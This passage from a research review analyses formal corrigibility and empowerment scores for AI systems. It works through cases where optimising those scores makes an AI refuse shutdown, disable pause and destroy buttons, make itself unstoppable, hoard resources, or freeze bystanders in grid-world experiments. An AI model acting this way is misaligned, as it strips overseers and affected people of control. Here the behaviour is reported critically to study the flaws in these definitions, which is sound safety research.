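The other version subtracts a baseline equal to the second average or the result of taking no action, whichever is higher. Suppose everyone rates the result of no action at 0. Obedience then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and choosing Ruin on a match scores 0 − 0 = 0, because the AI can't push the baseline below 0.

Whether the floor works depends on whose inaction sets it. If the person's inaction sets it, the AI also decides what happens when no order arrives. In the smallest case, people always give an order, so the AI loses nothing by planning Ruin for when they don't. The floor then falls to −1, and the destructive policy scores 1 again. If the AI's inaction sets it, as in Harms's comparison with the null policy, the floor stays where it is and this problem doesn't arise. But the formula still subtracts a term that the AI can influence whenever the term is above the floor, so an AI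 could still gain by making outcomes somewhat worse.

Another reviewer had paid little attention to the formula and saw no clear need for one, given how developers currently build AI. He valued the essays mainly for explaining corrigibility as a single goal. Harms had preferred training on carefully chosen examples over an equation, so the withdrawal does little damage to that approach. It matters more for the part of Potham and Harms's plan that would reward AI agents directly using a formal metric.

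### New attempts at a definition

In 2026 Harms began managing a fund for corrigibility research, with at least $200,000 to award that year. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he describes the number of people working directly on corrigibility, including on formal definitions, as "vanishingly tiny". The first round of grants attracted more than 100 applications. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he reports that almost none proposed to define corrigibility mathematically. He still considers formal definitions an extremely valuable way to test intuitions, though he sees a limited role for them in building AI with current methods.

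One of the eight grants funds a new attempt to define corrigibility. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist, will receive $20,000 for eight weeks of work. They plan to base the definition on things researchers can observe, such as the instructions developers give a system and records of people correcting it. They then hope to prove that an AI that meets the definition will shut down when asked and follow instructions safely. Harms is unsure they will make progress.

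Wang and Liu intend to check their proofs in Lean, a programming language that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Lean can't check whether a definition captures what people mean by corrigibility, but it would have rejected any proof that the best policy under Harms's formula always obeys, because the case with two houses is a counterexample.

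## Keeping options open for values the person does not have

In every power score, what a person really wants counts for only a small share of the total. An AI may therefore pass over help the person would value and instead help with goals they will never have. Repairing the subtracted baseline would not fix this.

### The right tool or a general one

Suppose a score gives equal weight to 20 goals Ana might have, but her only actual goal is to play the piano piece. Before she asks for anything, an AI can prepare one of two tools. A piano-teaching program would guarantee that she could play the piece but wouldn't help with the other 19 goals. A general study planner would give her a 30% chance of reaching whichever goal she pursued.

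The piano program scores 1. The planner scores 20 × 0.3 = 6 if the AI adds up the chances, and 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 with Heitzig and Potham's usual exponent, ζ = 2. Either way the AI provides the planner, and Ana's chance of playing at the wedding is 30% instead of 100%. The AI would make the same choice even if it knew that she wanted to play, because the score doesn't use that knowledge.

With a weaker planner, the choice depends on ζ.

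| Ana's chance of reaching any one goal with the planner | Planner's score, plain sum | Planner's score, ζ = 2 | Piano program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

With a plain sum, the planner scores higher if it gives her more than a 5% chance of achieving each goal. With ζ = 2, it has to give her more than about a 22% chance.

But a higher ζ doesn't reliably help Ana. A program for any of the other 19 goals would also score 1, so an AI that prefers specialised programs has no reason to pick the piano program. If it picks at random, her chance of playing the piece is 5%, half her chance under even the weaker planner.

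Most of this loss disappears if Ana can say which program she wants before the AI builds it. An AI that offers to build any of the 20 programs on request scores 20 if she always asks for the right one. Even if she asked for the wrong one half the time, it would score 5 with ζ = 2, well above the planner's 1.8. The loss remains mainly for help that must be in place before anyone asks for it, and for choices that nobody can reverse.

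Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals Ana seems likely to have, which would also reduce the loss. By adjusting how fast the AI learns and forgets these weights, designers could set it anywhere between only empowering people and only assisting them. If the weights add up to 1 and ζ = 2, the AI would build the piano program once the piano goal had more than 9% of the weight. But the sampling distribution Q would no longer be fixed.

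### Shutdown over one step and over many

Harms tested his formula on a shutdown problem with three stages. The AI acts first and could disable the off switch, then the person gives a command, and then the AI responds. Even if the AI knows that the person almost certainly wants it off, it doesn't shut down at the first stage, because it could then no longer respond to any other command. Instead, it helps the person express themselves and prepares to carry out whatever they might say, then shuts down when they tell it to.

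Most people would want this behaviour from a machine that might be wrong about its owner. But Harms noted that the example leaves out part of the original problem, in which the AI does useful work until someone stops it. To include that work, he needed a person who gives several commands over time, so he calculated a score for each moment and averaged the scores.

Averaging over time can turn an obedient AI into one that refuses to shut down. Suppose an AI cooks whatever Queen Alice orders. Her power over her dinner is 42.5 on evenings when the AI runs and 0 on evenings when it doesn't. A working off switch would add 10 points. On the first of ten evenings, she tells it to cook one last dinner and then shut down for good.

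If the AI obeys the command, Alice's power is 52.5 that evening and 0 on the other nine, an average of 5.25. If it ignores the command and keeps cooking, the average is 42.5. The figures are invented, but ignoring the command scores higher whenever the AI's future help is worth more than control over the switch. This holds even if Alice has said for years that she will never want the AI back, because the score draws the values of each future Alice from Q.

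Harms expected the same reasoning to make the AI hoard resources. If the palace has enough flour for ten dinners and Alice orders a banquet that would use all of it, obeying would empower one Alice at the expense of nine others, even if none of those nine wants bread.

Past commands create another problem. Suppose that on Monday Alice orders a statue to stand in the courtyard forever, and on Tuesday she orders the AI to remove it. The AI can't satisfy both orders, and if both days have equal weight, it has no reason to prefer the later one. Harms's own example was a command to turn everything within reach into paperclips, which no number of later retractions would erase. He wasn't sure this was entirely bad, since a person who developed a brain tumour also couldn't cancel an earlier command to make the world good.

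The research plan by Potham and Harms describes a quite different AI, which preserves itself only as a tool for its principal. A shutdown command immediately overrides this self-preservation. Some of the plan's short stories for training language models involve saving resources. In one, the AI finds a refrigerator open and closes it, since the principal can warm the food later but can't make it fresh again once it spoils. It then tells the principal, in case the door was open for a reason. In another, the AI notices that it is using more resources than it needs, plans to cut its use to 80%, and checks that the principal agrees.

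These AIs also reason that resources can be spent later but not recovered once spent, but here an order determines what the AI should do. In a third story, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the usable cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms label this a failure. An AI that kept the cans for some future principal would fail in the same way.

### Weighting the present

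Harms's proposed remedy was to give the present moment much more weight than the past or future. A real machine has to work out the time from clocks and memories, so he suggested weighting each moment by the probability the AI assigns to that moment being the present. As the AI becomes more certain of the time, it acts increasingly for the person as they are now. This doesn't make it shortsighted, because the present person can care about the future.

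For Alice's cook, obeying the shutdown command now scores 52.5 multiplied by the weight on the first evening, while refusing still scores 42.5. So the cook obeys if it is more than 81% sure which evening it is. If the off switch added only 1 point, the cook would need to be about 98% sure. An AI whose help is very valuable would therefore be harder to switch off when it was confused about the time.

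A reader raised a different worry. An AI that cares only about today's principal can predict that tomorrow it will care about tomorrow's principal, so it might alter itself today to keep serving today's. The reader also thought that an AI with no concern for later events might plan poorly.

Harms first replied that, under the intended idea of corrigibility, an AI that noticed this feature of its design would point it out and ask whether it was a flaw. If the AI knew that the principal already understood the feature, it would leave it unchanged. He then argued from the mathematics that the AI's later behaviour is one of the outcomes that today's principal may care about. The AI would therefore alter itself if, and only if, today's command showed that the principal wanted this.

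He conceded that this depends on how the AI expects people with other values to behave. If nearly all the sampled people who say "make paperclips" want only paperclips, the AI will treat the command as a request to make paperclips forever.

Suppose two kinds of people give that command. Fanatics rate an unstoppable AI at 100 and a stoppable one at 0. Office workers who need a box of paperclips rate the unstoppable AI at −100 and the stoppable one at 100. The AI does best by making itself unstoppable if fanatics have more than two-thirds of the weight. Harms's preference for simple value functions makes this more likely, because "the more paperclips the better" is simpler than "one box, then stop". If each extra bit of description halved the weight, a two-bit difference would give fanatics 80% of it. The reader accepted the reply but still doubted that an AI trained to care only about the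 short term could compete with others.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) has a similar focus on the present but doesn't use a power score. It starts from nearly any goal and has the AI predict the reward it would get if it could block changes to itself without penalty. The AI then chooses each action for that predicted reward alone, ignoring later steps. Since the prediction already assumes the AI can block changes, it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The paper shows that such goals discourage deliberate self-modification, and reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models prompted with the method. Its result doesn't automatically extend to Harms's remedy, where the present principal's values can cover what the AI does next year.

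### Pause and destroy buttons

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that faces the same conflict between a person's control over it and the help it could give them later. The robot can disable either of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. They concluded that it would usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, but might disable both if it considered its help very empowering.

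In the model, a person has y options while the robot is helping and x options without it. Each working button adds one option. With a single person and simple settings, the robot's penalty at each step is 1 divided by the number of options.

Suppose y is 100, x is 50 and the pause button works. A working destroy button would raise the person's options from 101 to 102, lowering the penalty by about 0.0001 per step. If the person pressed it, the penalty would rise by about 0.01 at every later step, which adds up to about 1 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot expects a 1% chance of a press at each step, the button adds about 0.01 per step to the expected penalty. That is about 100 times what it removes, so the robot disables it.

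Heitzig and Potham calculate that if the chance of a press is only 0.1%, the robot would enable the destroy button once the person had about 92 options without it. The button therefore works mainly when the robot expects nobody to press it and would make little difference if somebody did.

A pause costs the robot less because the person can end it. With a 1% chance of each button being used, Heitzig and Potham report that the robot would disable both only if the person had about one option without it. But this figure appears to be too low. Suppose the person has 20 options without the robot and keeps it paused 1% of the time. With a working pause button, the average penalty is

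0.99 × 1/101 + 0.01 × 1/21 = 0.0103

With both buttons disabled, the penalty is 1/100 = 0.01, so disabling them is better. The break-even point is about 49 options, so the robot would disable both buttons whenever its help roughly doubled the person's options. Heitzig and Potham's lower figure comes from comparing disabled buttons with a working destroy button, and that comparison seems to leave out the chance that the person destroys the robot while it is active.

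Their 2026 paper counts the options differently, which gives the robot much more reason to keep the pause button working. Each goal combines the robot's state with whatever else the person might want, such as "pizza, with the robot paused". A working pause button then doubles the person's options instead of adding one. With the same 1% chance and the same simple penalty, the robot would keep the button working unless its help multiplied the person's options by about 100. Whether anyone can stop the robot can therefore depend on how the designers write the list of goals.

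The robot reasons in much the same way about anything that could permanently reduce a person's options. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a pill that causes an irreversible coma. If the person has 100 options while awake, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to that, but the robot applies the same arithmetic to someone who has thought carefully and wants the robot gone, because in both cases the person's actual wish is only one of the possible goals the robot considers.

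### Power that the robot gains along the way

A robot that opens boxes of switches and keeps the ones people can't read can end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from a robot that does research and shares its findings, if some of those findings can be understood only by the robot.

In the basic version of the switch example, the robot has no reason to use the switches it keeps. Suppose each box contains ten switches, four with labels that people can read. After 20 boxes, people control 80 switches and the robot controls 120, which it leaves alone because using them would delay opening the next box. But if the robot must flip the switches it kept from one box before the next will open, it will flip them, using its power over parts of the world without knowing what anyone wants there.

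Heitzig and Potham also consider what happens if some switches would destroy the world. Their robot sometimes chooses a worse action by chance, so every dangerous switch it holds adds to the risk. If dangerous switches become more common from box to box, the expected loss eventually exceeds the benefit people get from new switches, and the robot does better if it stops opening boxes.

A robot that errs more often has reason to stop sooner, but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the robot plan as if it were more error-prone than it is. This would make it more cautious, but only about dangers that its model of the world includes.

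### Whether total human power has to rise

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it may seem undesirable for the robot to refuse to be switched off, gain power over people or shift power between people. They argue that it is unclear whether these actions are bad, because the robot takes them only when they increase total human power. In 2026 they added that they meant power as measured by their own formula.

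The qualification matters because the robot decides using estimates. Suppose a person has 25 options without the robot and 30 with it, using the 2025 way of counting. A robot that estimated these numbers correctly would leave the pause button working, but one that wrongly estimated that its help gave the person 100 options would disable the button. It would calculate that this increased total human power when it actually reduced it, and people would lose the button just when they needed it to correct the robot's mistake.

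Even if the estimates are right, the total can rise while someone loses their only choice. Suppose Carl's one remaining choice is whether to destroy a robot he doesn't want in his village. Two neighbours have eight options each with the robot's help and two each without it. The robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X small, where X is each person's number of options.

| Situation | Carl's options | Each neighbour's options | Sum of 1/X |
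|---|---|---|---|
| Button works, robot running | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Button disabled, robot running | 1 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Robot destroyed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The robot leaves the button working if Carl is unlikely to press it. It disables the button if Carl is so likely to press it that the robot expects to be destroyed for more than about 40% of the future. The formula protects one person's last choice against gains to one other person, but Carl has two neighbours, and their combined gains can outweigh his choice.

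One can defend the robot, since Carl would be taking away most of his neighbours' options, and a village council might also stop him. But a council can hear Carl's reasons and consider how much each person minds, while the robot compares only numbers of options. Heitzig and Potham's defence is most convincing when one person gains and nobody loses. When people's interests conflict, the defence depends on the formula weighing them correctly, which is the point in dispute.

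The defence also doesn't cover the risk from the robot's own power. A person's options are measured as if the robot will keep following its policy. If it later malfunctions or someone steals it, the harm done with the 120 switches it kept could outweigh the benefit of the 80 it handed over. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan for a small chance of turning against people. This would account for some of the risk, but designers would have to choose how large that chance is.

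### Bystanders

Heitzig and Potham's total is at least meant to include everyone, while the score of an assistant that empowers only its user counts only that user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests how often such an assistant reduces a bystander's influence over what happens next, compared with an assistant that acts at random.

The experiments used 400 randomly generated grid worlds, each five squares by five. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each moved towards their own goal and got a new one when they reached it. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One version of the assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of worlds in which the bystander lost influence.

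| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increased the user's empowerment | Assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% could come from an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them. The differences between the two assistants in the last two rows are stronger evidence, because both faced the same worlds. In the first two rows, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

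The results partly favour assistants that ignore what the user actually wants. The paper suggests that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's future as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

Ignoring goals didn't prevent every kind of harm. Some empowerment assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another world, the bystander started trapped in a corner. Moving one box would have freed them, but the user's goals never appeared there, so the assistant left the box where it was.

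In 106 worlds where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's score increased that empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The combined score gave both people equal weight, and the paper finds no objective way to decide whose power should count for more.

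The assistant also has to know who the bystanders are and what each of them can do. That is feasible in a grid with two people, but a scheduling assistant that books the last meeting room every Monday may never learn who else needed it.
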